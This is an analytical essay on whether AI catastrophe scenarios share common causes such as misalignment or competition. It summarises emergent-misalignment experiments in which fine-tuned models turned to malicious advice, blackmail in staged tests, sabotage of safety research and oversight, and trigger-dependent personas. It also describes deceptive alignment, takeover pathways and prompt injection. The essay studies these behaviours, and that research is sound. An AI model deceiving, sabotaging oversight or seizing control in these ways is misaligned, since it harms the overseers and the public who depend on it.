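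A further disagreement was about how strong competition is. If companies that spend nothing on human welfare always win, caring for people is a luxury that nobody can afford for long. Christiano thought this effect was very slow. If the average investor saves 99% of their income and he saves only 95%, he estimated that his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Under the simplest model of compound growth, in which wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, his wealth would grow by a factor of

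10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900,

so his share would fall by only about a third. Critch accepted that supporting humans would cost little in the long run. He expected the damage to come earlier, when groups that ignore human values gain a small advantage and their rivals copy them in order to keep up.

The two men also disagreed about which work was most valuable. Critch wanted more new researchers to study cooperation, while Christiano thought alignment was the easiest way to make progress on the problem. In the same discussion, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system or group at no more than about 3%. He gave no calculation for either estimate.

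To reconcile the two positions, Rohin Shah suggested that the production web story needed both a coordination failure and an alignment failure, and that largely fixing either would make it implausible. Critch agreed. On that view, the story is evidence for both candidate causes, but it cannot show which of them causes more of the other scenarios.

### What extinction would require

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Vermeer's team that RAND published in May 2025, found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, according to The Sociable. AI could still do great damage if somebody programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. An operator could do all three with a perfectly aligned system.

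Besides the greenhouse-gas scenario in Vermeer's essay, the team studied two others:

- **Nuclear war.** The report says AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons at present, because command systems have strict safeguards. As ABC News reports, this could change if states gave AI a part in the decision to launch, or if an AI system got into the command systems without permission.
- **An engineered pathogen.** Attackers create new pathogens in a laboratory and take them to several places, where they infect large populations. The researchers expected humans to oversee and carry out such an attack. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* describes pandemics as a bigger extinction threat in the team's view than nuclear war or climate change.

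Vermeer lists what an AI system would need to cause human extinction, starting with the goal of doing so. If AI were aligned, that goal would have to come from a person. Many people have wanted to destroy an enemy, but very few have wanted to kill everyone, including themselves. Full alignment might therefore reduce the risk of extinction by these routes more than it reduces the risk of a catastrophe that kills millions.

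Critch's production web is an exception, if it is possible. Nobody in that story wants extinction, which comes as a side effect of production. Vermeer held that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. The two claims are compatible because RAND did not study Critch's story, so the finding that extinction requires intent applies only to the three cases RAND studied.

The other things on Vermeer's list, such as control of physical systems, are shared preconditions rather than a common cause. A risk depends on how often somebody attacks or something goes wrong, and on how likely each such event is to end in catastrophe. Suppose terrorists try to release an engineered virus twice in a decade, with a 1% chance of success each time. If AI raises the chance of success to 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from about 2% to almost 10%. If nobody makes an attempt, the chance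 of a catastrophe is zero however capable the AI is.

A dangerous capability mainly affects the second part, while competition can affect the first part in many scenarios at once, for instance by pushing armies to automate before they are ready. Competition also brings new capabilities sooner, so the two causes are not fully separate. The remedies also have different drawbacks. Removing an AI system's skill with pathogens would take away a tool for developing vaccines, while reducing the pressure to rush would not.

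### Are the mechanisms separate?

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish misaligned systems, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, and write that these "need not share the same causes or require the same safeguards". The coup and the fast takeover support this view. Better alignment would prevent the takeover but could help the plotters. Limits on one person's power over an army of machines would obstruct the plotters but do little about a system that had already escaped.

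Their claim is fairly weak, however, because mechanisms that need not share a cause may still share one in practice. They list competition as one mechanism among several, but a race can also lead to organisational failure, another mechanism on the list. They accept that mechanisms can interact and object only to putting everything into a single equation, so someone who thinks competition contributes to most of the scenarios could agree with them.

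### Removing one factor at a time

The table below applies the counterfactual test to the scenarios in this section, with the misaligned takeovers as a comparison. Each entry is a judgment. "Stops" means the scenario could not happen as described, and "weakens" means it would be less likely or less severe. Malicious intent includes intending to seize power illegally. Competitive pressure is the pressure to keep up with commercial or military rivals, and dangerous capability is the AI ability the scenario depends on.

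| Scenario | Remove misalignment | Remove malicious intent | Remove competitive pressure | Remove dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Stops | No effect | Weakens | Stops |
| War that AI helps to start | Weakens (disputed) | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Terrorist attack with an engineered virus | No effect (disputed) | Stops | Weakens | Weakens |
| AI-enabled coup | No effect (disputed) | Stops | Weakens (disputed) | Stops |
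| Production web | Stops (disputed) | No effect | Stops | Stops |
| Gradual disempowerment | Weakens (disputed) | No effect | Weakens (disputed) | Stops |
| Accumulative collapse | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens (disputed) |

Competitive pressure is the only factor besides capability that has an effect in every row. But "weakens" could mean a fall of 1% or 90%, and nobody has measured which. A factor that stops two scenarios may matter more than one that slightly weakens all seven.

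The disputed entries depend on these points:

- **War and misalignment.** Aligned advisers could warn leaders about a disaster, as Shulman expects. They could also be sincerely wrong, or serve a leader who wants the war.
- **Terrorism and misalignment.** The attacker's AI system already does what he asks, so better alignment with users would not stop him and might help. Alignment with a developer who forbids such requests would make the attack harder.
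- **Coups and misalignment.** Obedient systems help a plotter, while systems that put the law first obstruct him. "No effect" is a compromise between these two kinds of alignment.
- **Coups and competition.** Rivalry between states gives a leader an excuse to concentrate power and automate the army quickly. But if one company or government ended the race by winning it, a small group could control all of the most capable systems. An agreement among several rivals to slow down would carry less of this danger.
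- **The production web and misalignment.** Christiano would say "stops", because the systems in the story fail their owners. Critch would accept that for perfect alignment, but he expects companies to settle for less under pressure from their competitors.
- **Gradual disempowerment and misalignment.** Aligned systems would give people honest warnings and help them to organise. The companies and officials who benefit from the change would have equally capable help in resisting them.
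- **Gradual disempowerment and competition.** Without rivals to keep up with, companies and governments could afford to keep people in charge. They might still hand decisions over because it was cheaper or more convenient, so the change could be slower but end the same way.
- **Accumulative collapse and capability.** Many of the small harms come from ordinary systems, such as those that spread false information or monitor people. Removing only the most dangerous abilities would leave most of these in place, while removing all the abilities that contribute would mean giving up much of what people use AI for.

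## Do experiments trace different kinds of AI misbehaviour to one source?

The counterfactual table treats misalignment as a single, removable factor, but the word covers behaviour as different as flattering a user, cheating on a test and sabotaging safety research. If experiments show that one change inside a model can produce all of these, that gives some support for grouping them, and one remedy might reduce them together. Misalignment is a weaker candidate for the common cause of several catastrophes if each behaviour has its own origin and needs its own remedy.

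Researchers can investigate this by training a model to misbehave in one narrow way and then checking what else has changed.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader and often worse behaviour.

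The experiment had two controls. In one, the model gave secure code in answer to the same requests. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the second control used identical answers, the insecure code alone can't explain the broad misalignment. Betley's team suggested that the apparent intention matters, because a helper who hides a flaw from a trusting user seems malicious, unlike one who supplies a teaching example.

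*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one version of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Personas inside the model

OpenAI researchers then looked for the internal change behind the spread. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the spread doesn't depend on training with code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers in the same fields had no such effect.

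The misbehaviour also spread when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers. A reward is only a number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they suspected that the model already contained some representation of broad misbehaviour, which the training strengthened.

To find it, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. They had 2.1 million features to search:

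1. They compared each feature's average activity before and after the bad training, and picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
2. They artificially raised and lowered each of these to see whether the model's behaviour changed.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest control over misalignment and looked at the texts that activate them.

The strongest feature responds to passages such as quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The activity level also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their tests detected any misbehaviour.

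Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters while it trains on huge amounts of text. A malicious character would write code with hidden security flaws, so training a model on such code strengthens that character, including its other habits. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some models they trained with reinforcement learning.

This is the strongest evidence for a shared source, because the researchers changed the feature directly and several kinds of behaviour changed with it. But the results fit several related sources better than a single one. The ten features had different effects. Raising the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas raising a feature linked to sarcasm did produce factual errors. Behaviour also depended on the kind of bad training. Models trained on insecure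 code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

### From cheating to sabotage

Developers rarely train a model on thousands of deliberately bad answers, but they can easily reward cheating (the specification gaming described earlier) by accident. In an experiment Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on programming tasks with loopholes. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learnt to cheat also cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research. Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, prevented most of this spread, although the model still cheated.

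Jose and Stastny reproduced both results in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat, and then measured its behaviour in conversations and staged situations. In one situation, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to give the model a larger role.

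Models that had learnt to cheat scored worse on these tests than models that had not. Inoculated models also cheated, but they scored about as well as models that had never learnt to cheat. As with the insecure code for teaching, the behaviour in training stayed much the same and only its apparent meaning changed.

Jose and Stastny also tried to provide this protection in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described cheating favourably and kept to that view in debates. But after it learnt to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

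Another set of documents, which linked cheating to particular ethical views, did work as intended. Models trained on them adopted those views when they later learnt to cheat. The associations a model learns from text therefore seem to partly determine which behaviours spread together. A model may link insecure code with praise for Nazis because people write about villains as having such traits together, so a model trained on different text might group its failures differently.

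Other attempts had weaker results. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues, who also repeated Anthropic's experiment, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it showed no misalignment on their main test, which measures malice and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, though it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona was also more active in this model, so the same internal feature can accompany a much narrower change in behaviour.

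### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Whether some remedies appear to work may also depend on the questions researchers ask afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues took models that seemed safe and tested them with prompts that resembled the bad part of their training data. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Model and training | Ordinary prompts | Prompts resembling the bad data |
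|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% (user is bored on a fishing trip) |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row shows that Betley's control training led to more misalignment than it first appeared to, at least in GPT-4.1. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time after the same training.

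Misalignment can also remain after inoculation. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. When asked its name in the same format as the 90 answers, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But when the instruction appeared again in the test, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often made the model answer "Hitler".

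These results complicate the idea of one source that is either present or absent, because a model can behave like different characters in different contexts. The remedies still usually made misalignment rarer, even with the triggering prompts. The problem was also smaller when GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works.

Most of these experiments use a few kinds of data that researchers already expected to cause misbehaviour. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested more combinations, using 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each combination, they checked whether training on the dataset made the failure significantly more common. It did in only about 22% of their final set of test cases.

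That figure is not the share of harmful datasets that cause a spread, because some of the 32 were harmless and each dataset was counted once for every failure. Another of Chen and colleagues' results supports a shared source. They had an AI system read each dataset and rate how strongly and coherently it pushed a model towards each failure. A dataset's highest rating had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of different failures that appeared after training. So a dataset that pushes a model strongly towards one failure tends to cause several. However, they measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what a model does in a real task.

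### Consistent goals or a hot mess?

So far the question has been whether different failures have the same unintended goal or character behind them. Some failures may have no steady goal behind them at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these possibilities by giving a model the same task many times and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

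*Bias* is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its results differ between attempts. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a canteen needs 100 meals a day. One AI system always orders 120. Another orders 80 on half the days and 120 on the rest. Both have an average squared error of 400. The first system's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0, and it behaves as if it had the wrong target. The second system orders the right number on average, so its error is all variance and its incoherence is 1.

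Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and several Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because hard questions take longer, the researchers compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent.

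The effect of model size on incoherence depended on the task. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors overall.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, many serious failures would have little in common with a planned takeover, which requires a system to stick to its aim over a long period. Checking a system's work or averaging several attempts might prevent these failures, but giving it better goals would not. Averaging is hard to use when the system acts in the real world, because people often can't undo an action and try again.

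The results are weaker evidence against dangerous misalignment than they first appear. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that is inconsistent, so it can rise even while the consistent part, the bias, grows. For example, if a model's error is 20 on a short task and half of it is bias, the bias is 10. If its error on a long task is 100 and a fifth of it is bias, the bias is 20.

The measure also compares separate attempts, so it reveals little about how purposeful each attempt is. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 30% of attempts, and the right rate is zero. If each blackmail counts as 1 and each honest attempt as 0, the mean squared error is 0.3, of which 0.09 is squared bias and 0.21 is variance. The model's incoherence is therefore 0.21/0.3, or 70%, even if it plans every blackmail carefully. Emergent misalignment would often look incoherent on this measure too, since it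 usually appears in only a fraction of a model's answers.

Finally, the main tests had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models' training objectives were meaningfully wrong for those tests. They worry that with a badly specified objective, bias would come to dominate as models become more capable. Newer systems can also work for much longer than the ones they tested. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents worked towards the same unintended end. This shows that such persistence is possible on long tasks, though one incident can't show how common it is.

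### Do remedies carry over?

If several failures have one source, a remedy for one should help with the others. Wang and colleagues found such a case in a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They trained it on correct health advice, and after 35 training steps of four examples each, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. With secure code instead of health advice, the figure was 0.1%.

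The health advice was less effective against the original fault. After retraining, that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on another subject had reduced the broad misbehaviour, but the insecure coding seemed to need its own remedy. The broad misbehaviour may also persist, since the tests by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that misalignment that has disappeared from ordinary questions may still appear in other contexts.

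A remedy can also reduce one failure and worsen another. *Consistency training* teaches a model to respond consistently, without labels showing which responses are right. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested it on models they had deliberately given four kinds of misalignment. It reduced cheating and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. The method removed failures that were easily disturbed and reinforced those that were already stable, so its effect depends on how consistent a failure is as well as what kind it is.

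The largest of these studies of remedies is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In it, AI agents invented and tested training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and cheating. For each failure, the best method also worked on a new test of that failure. But the experiments tracked only the failure the agents were trying to fix, so they can't show whether a remedy for deception also reduces sycophancy.

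Some remedies did not even carry over between tests of the same failure. One such failure was *prompt injection*, in which an AI system follows hostile instructions hidden in the material it processes. When the agents could see their score on only one test, their best method closed 71% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on that test. It closed 2% of the gap on a second test and made the model worse on a third. This may reflect how the agents searched more than the failure itself, since optimising for one score tends to produce tricks suited to that test. Methods that had to improve several tests at once generalised better.

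Chen and colleagues also had agents work on ten safety problems together, in two larger models. They scored 340 retrained versions of one model and 227 of the other, and 116 and 141 of these, respectively, improved on all ten problems. The most common setback was greater willingness to help with dangerous requests, but setbacks of this kind were rarely large. The ten problems can therefore be reduced together without serious conflict. This doesn't show that they share a source, because the agents were targeting all ten, and unrelated problems can also be treated at the same time.

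Many of the highest-scoring versions also did well on everything by refusing more requests. Chen and colleagues rejected versions that refused too many harmless requests. The best rejected version of the smaller model beat the best accepted one on nine of the ten problems. Because a system that does nothing does no harm, refusing reduces many failures at once, whether or not they share a cause.

### From one model's answers to a catastrophe

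Together, the experiments moderately support grouping some failures under misalignment. The same narrow training can cause malicious advice, deception and sabotage beyond the training task, and a few internal features can control much of this spread. Sycophancy and incoherent errors fit the group less well, because a remedy that reduces other failures can increase sycophancy, and incoherent errors need not involve a wrong goal.

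But even if one model's bad answers share a source, that does not show that takeover, war and economic disempowerment share a cause. If engineers could switch off the toxic persona in every AI system, the wars and the gradual loss of influence described earlier could still happen, because neither requires a misaligned system.

A better argument for a wider connection is that many institutions use copies of the same few models. If a training mistake gave one of those models a malicious character, the same fault could appear in banks, laboratories and armies at once, and several disasters could begin with it. But that fault would explain only disasters that require an AI system to misbehave.

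To measure the connection, researchers would need to know how often each kind of catastrophe depends on such a fault, which none of these experiments estimates. If the fault were necessary in 30 of every 40 possible futures that end in an AI takeover, but in only 2 of every 40 that end in a catastrophic war, removing it would cut the risk of takeover by 75% and the risk of war by 5%.

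## When is it better to list risks separately, and when to group them by cause?

Suppose banks, hospitals and laboratories all use the same AI model, and there is a 20% chance it has a dangerous hidden fault. If it does, the fault could cause a financial collapse, a pandemic and a long power grid failure, each with a 50% chance and independently of the others. If the model has no fault, none of the three happens.

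Each catastrophe then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%. The probability of at least one is

0.2 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.175.

Someone who saw only a list of three 10% risks might treat them as unrelated and calculate

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

Treating the risks as unrelated also makes a defence against one of them look more useful than it is. A perfect defence against pandemics would appear to lower the total risk by 8.1 percentage points, but it would actually lower it by only 2.5, because three-quarters of the futures with a pandemic also contain one of the other catastrophes. Removing the shared fault would lower the total to zero, and cutting the chance of that fault from 20% to about 17% would achieve as much as the perfect pandemic defence.

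Grouping can also go wrong. Suppose the 10% risk of a pandemic comes from terrorists who don't use the faulty model. The total is then

1 − (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.235,

where 0.15 is the chance that the fault causes at least one of the other two catastrophes. Removing the fault would leave a 10% risk. A government that had wrongly put all three catastrophes under one cause would expect no risk at all, and might have turned down a pandemic defence worth 8.5 points because it seemed to be worth 2.5.

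| | No shared cause | All three share the cause | Pandemic is separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one catastrophe | 27.1% | 17.5% | 23.5% |
| All three catastrophes | 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Fall from a perfect pandemic defence | 8.1 points | 2.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Risk left after removing the fault | 27.1% | 0% | 10% |

The overlap matters less if the harms add up. The average number of catastrophes is 0.3 in every column, so if each killed a million people, the expected death toll would always be 300,000 and the pandemic defence would save 100,000 lives on average. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the better measure when a single catastrophe would be final, as with extinction or a permanent AI takeover. Even when the harms add up, a shared cause makes it much more likely that a government will have to fight a pandemic without electricity or working banks.

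### Shared causes in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades using fault trees, the diagrams described earlier that work backwards from an accident. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of the method to a reactor safety study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

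For example, a reactor might lose its cooling if the power grid fails and neither of its two emergency diesel generators starts. These three failures form a *minimal cut set*, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines as a smallest combination of failures that causes the accident. But if both generators draw fuel from the same tank, a grid failure and contaminated fuel are enough to cause the accident. Engineers call the loss of both generators to the contaminated fuel a *common-cause failure*.

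The *beta-factor model* is the simplest way to calculate its effect. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from the common cause. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, explains, the model treats all the components in a group as failing whenever the common cause occurs. Suppose each generator fails to start 1% of the time and β is 10% (both figures are only for illustration). The chance that both fail is about

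0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108,

or 1 in 925. If the failures were independent, it would be 1 in 10,000. Adding a third generator that used the same fuel would improve the odds only to about 1 in 1,000. Preventing the common cause would improve them to about 1 in 12,000 with just the two generators.

Backups that look different may still share a weakness. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that components from different manufacturers don't necessarily have different designs. Likewise, if a company uses one AI model to monitor another with similar training, both may miss the same danger.

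The beta-factor model is too simple for most AI scenarios, and for many reactors. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, which also cover cases where only some components fail together. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says these models also treat all the components in a group as equally reliable. That assumption is reasonable for two similar generators but not for a pandemic and a war.

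To group AI risks by cause, an analyst would have to estimate both how much of each risk a cause explains and how reliably it leads to harm. Contaminated fuel explains only a tenth of each generator's failures, but it always stops both generators. The fault in the AI model explains every catastrophe in the example, but when it is present, each catastrophe follows only half the time. There are no records of AI catastrophes to base such estimates on, whereas nuclear engineers can use records of real failures, which several countries have pooled since 1994 because many have too few of their own.

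Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, usually without justification. They point out that the number of possible correlations grows quickly, from 10 among five quantities to 45 among ten. The 24 risks in the 2025 Delphi study would have 276.

### Lists for rules and emergencies

A list of separate risks works well when people need to recognise a danger and act before they know its cause. For example, a company can test whether a model gives useful help with making a virus without knowing whether a terrorist or a misaligned system would use that help.

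The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes this approach. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* specifies four "systemic risks" that developers of the most advanced models must assess if they sign:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
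- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each of these, the developer has to define measurable levels of risk based on what its model can do, including at least one level the model hasn't reached. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that EU regulators will assume companies following the Code comply with the AI Act. At least one developer now uses the same four risks as the main categories of its safety framework.

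Such tests need clear thresholds. Jackson and colleagues say that company frameworks often rely on phrases too vague to enforce consistently, such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons. The tests also measure a precondition for harm, not how likely the harm is.

The Code sets its deadlines for reporting incidents by the type of harm, which people can usually see at once. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. If the deadline depended on the cause, a company could delay its report by arguing about whether its model was misaligned. The Code also requires a root cause analysis, but the full analysis can wait until the final report, which is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

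Lists also make it easier to assign responsibility. A biosecurity team can be responsible for the tests for viruses and a security team for the tests for hacking, but nobody in the company is responsible for "competition". The Code, however, divides responsibility by function instead of by risk. For example, it suggests that a head of research could manage the risks, while a chief risk officer with no responsibility for research or products supports and monitors that work.

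A list can also stop people from forgetting a risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that naming specific risks makes companies consider a wider range of risks than before. But risks left off the list may get less attention. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts of the Code included violations of fundamental rights among the core risks, but the third draft moved them to a category that developers have to address only if they find such a risk. The drafters thought that companies using a model in their own products should be responsible for those harms.

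The four entries overlap, as the categories on other lists do, but this does little harm in a checklist because nobody adds the entries together. The developer might just test for the same danger twice.

### Grouping for totals and budgets

Overlap matters when somebody adds up the risks or decides which to spend money on. The Code requires developers to judge whether a model's "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, as well as each separate risk, but leaves it to them to explain how. Four separate scores are not enough to judge the overall risk because the four risks can overlap, which was also the problem with adding up the 24 risks.

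The Code partly compensates with a separate list of *sources* of risk, such as misalignment with human intent, weak security and the ability to evade oversight. Any of these could contribute to several of the four main risks. The list leaves out competition between developers. That is understandable in rules for assessing one company's model, but a developer could complete the assessment without considering the main alternative to misalignment as a common cause.

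Grouping risks by cause draws attention to remedies that act earlier. It also shows when an apparent success has achieved little, because a cause that is blocked from producing one catastrophe may still produce another. In the opening example, blocking the pandemic left the chances of the other two catastrophes unchanged. But a misaligned AI system trying to cause harm might switch to another method, and the defence could then be worth even less than 2.5 points.

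How sure does a planner have to be that risks share a cause before acting on it? Suppose she has enough money either to halve the chance of the AI fault or to pay for the perfect pandemic defence. If the pandemic shares the fault as its cause, halving the chance of the fault lowers the total by 8.75 points and the defence lowers it by 2.5. If the pandemic is separate, the figures are 6.75 and 8.5. Let q be her probability that the cause is shared. The two choices are equally good when

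8.75q + 6.75(1 − q) = 2.5q + 8.5(1 − q),

which gives a q of about 0.22. She should therefore work on the fault if she thinks there is at least a 22% chance that the pandemic shares it. With other numbers the threshold could be much higher, but the calculation shows that grouping can be the better guide to spending even when the common cause is uncertain.

The usual mistake in listing risks separately is to count one disaster several times and overvalue defences against its separate forms. When risks are grouped by cause, the usual mistake is to attribute scenarios to a cause that doesn't explain them and neglect the risks that would remain without it. A broad label such as "misalignment" can also hide the need for several remedies. Rules are also harder to write about a cause that nobody can reliably measure. California's SB 53, for instance, defines catastrophic risks by their possible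 contribution to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which a court can count more easily than it can establish what an AI system was trying to do.

### Methods that record both

A bow-tie diagram puts one critical event in the middle, with its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In an example by Touzet and colleagues, the event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. One cause is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well to hide a goal its developers didn't intend. Tools for inspecting the system's reasoning might stop that cause from leading to a loss of control. If they fail, an internationally coordinated shutdown might still prevent a global catastrophe.

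A bow-tie diagram puts the causes of an event on the left and its consequences on the right, so researchers can work on the causes while emergency planners work on the consequences. Drawing one for each risk would also reveal shared causes, because the same entry would appear on the left of several diagrams. However, a bow-tie needs a clear event in the middle, so it is a poor fit for a gradual loss of human influence. Causes and consequences can also be hard to separate. Touzet and colleagues list "AI pursues its own goals" as a consequence of losing control, but a deceptively aligned system would already have been pursuing its own goals before control was lost.

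Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree to examine a single takeover scenario in more detail. The catastrophe requires six conditions:

1. An AI system can in principle become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
2. People build a system that can start this process.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
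5. The system doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

An AND gate joins the conditions, so preventing any one would stop the scenario. Misalignment corresponds to the fourth and fifth conditions, so in this tree it is necessary but not sufficient for the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum also add possible remedies to the diagram, with arrows to the events they could affect. Encouraging safety research has 30 arrows, and its effect could differ at each point. One remedy can therefore act on many parts of the tree without those parts being grouped as one risk.

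The fault tree includes no probabilities, and the correct type is uncertain for two of its logic gates. One of these gates joins four safety measures that developers could build into the system before it starts improving itself. It is unclear whether one working measure would be enough or all four would have to work. Suppose each has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, the overall chance of failure is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If all four have to work, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. More precise estimates for the individual measures would do little to narrow that range. A common cause would raise the lower figure. If a tenth of each measure's failures came from one misunderstanding that defeated all four, it would rise to about 3.5%.

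*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) combines grouping and listing more directly. Chin describes six risks by seven features, such as whether anybody intends the harm and whether it comes from one AI agent or several. Risks that share a feature may share a remedy. For example, biological attacks and cyberattacks are both intentional, so checking customers' identities could reduce both. Chin then maps a separate pathway for each risk, from a *hazard* through an event to its consequences, to find remedies specific to that risk.

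In the pathway for gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on the previous step having happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Companies use capable AI throughout the economy | 80% |
| AI displaces most people from paid work | 40% |
| People can't afford basic necessities | 25% |
| They permanently lose control over their lives | 50% |

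Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 4% chance of the final outcome. A guaranteed income that halved the probability of the third step would reduce this to 2%. Weaker competition might slow the change, lowering the probability of the first step to 70%, the second to 30%, and the final outcome to about 2.6%. The guaranteed income is the better remedy for this pathway, and it fits Chin's view that most remedies have to come late in the process because people want AI that can do useful work.

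The comparison changes if competition also contributes to other catastrophes. Suppose weaker competition would lower the risk of war and the risk of an AI takeover from 4% to 3% each. In 1,000 futures, the guaranteed income would prevent 20 catastrophes, all of them gradual losses of control. Weaker competition would prevent about 34: 14 gradual losses of control, 10 wars and 10 takeovers. A pathway for gradual loss of control alone would leave out the wars and takeovers.

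Chin acknowledges that each pathway shows only one way a risk could unfold, and that real risks may combine, for instance if an AI race leads an authoritarian state to attack another country's autonomous weapons. Assigning features to a risk also takes judgment. Chin writes that gradual loss of control may come from competent or incompetent AI, but the summary table lists only competent AI. The choice of hazard matters more than the features for finding a common cause. Chin usually chooses a capability as the hazard, because a capability can do good or harm. Misalignment and competition then count as additional sources of risk, even where they explain why the capability does harm.

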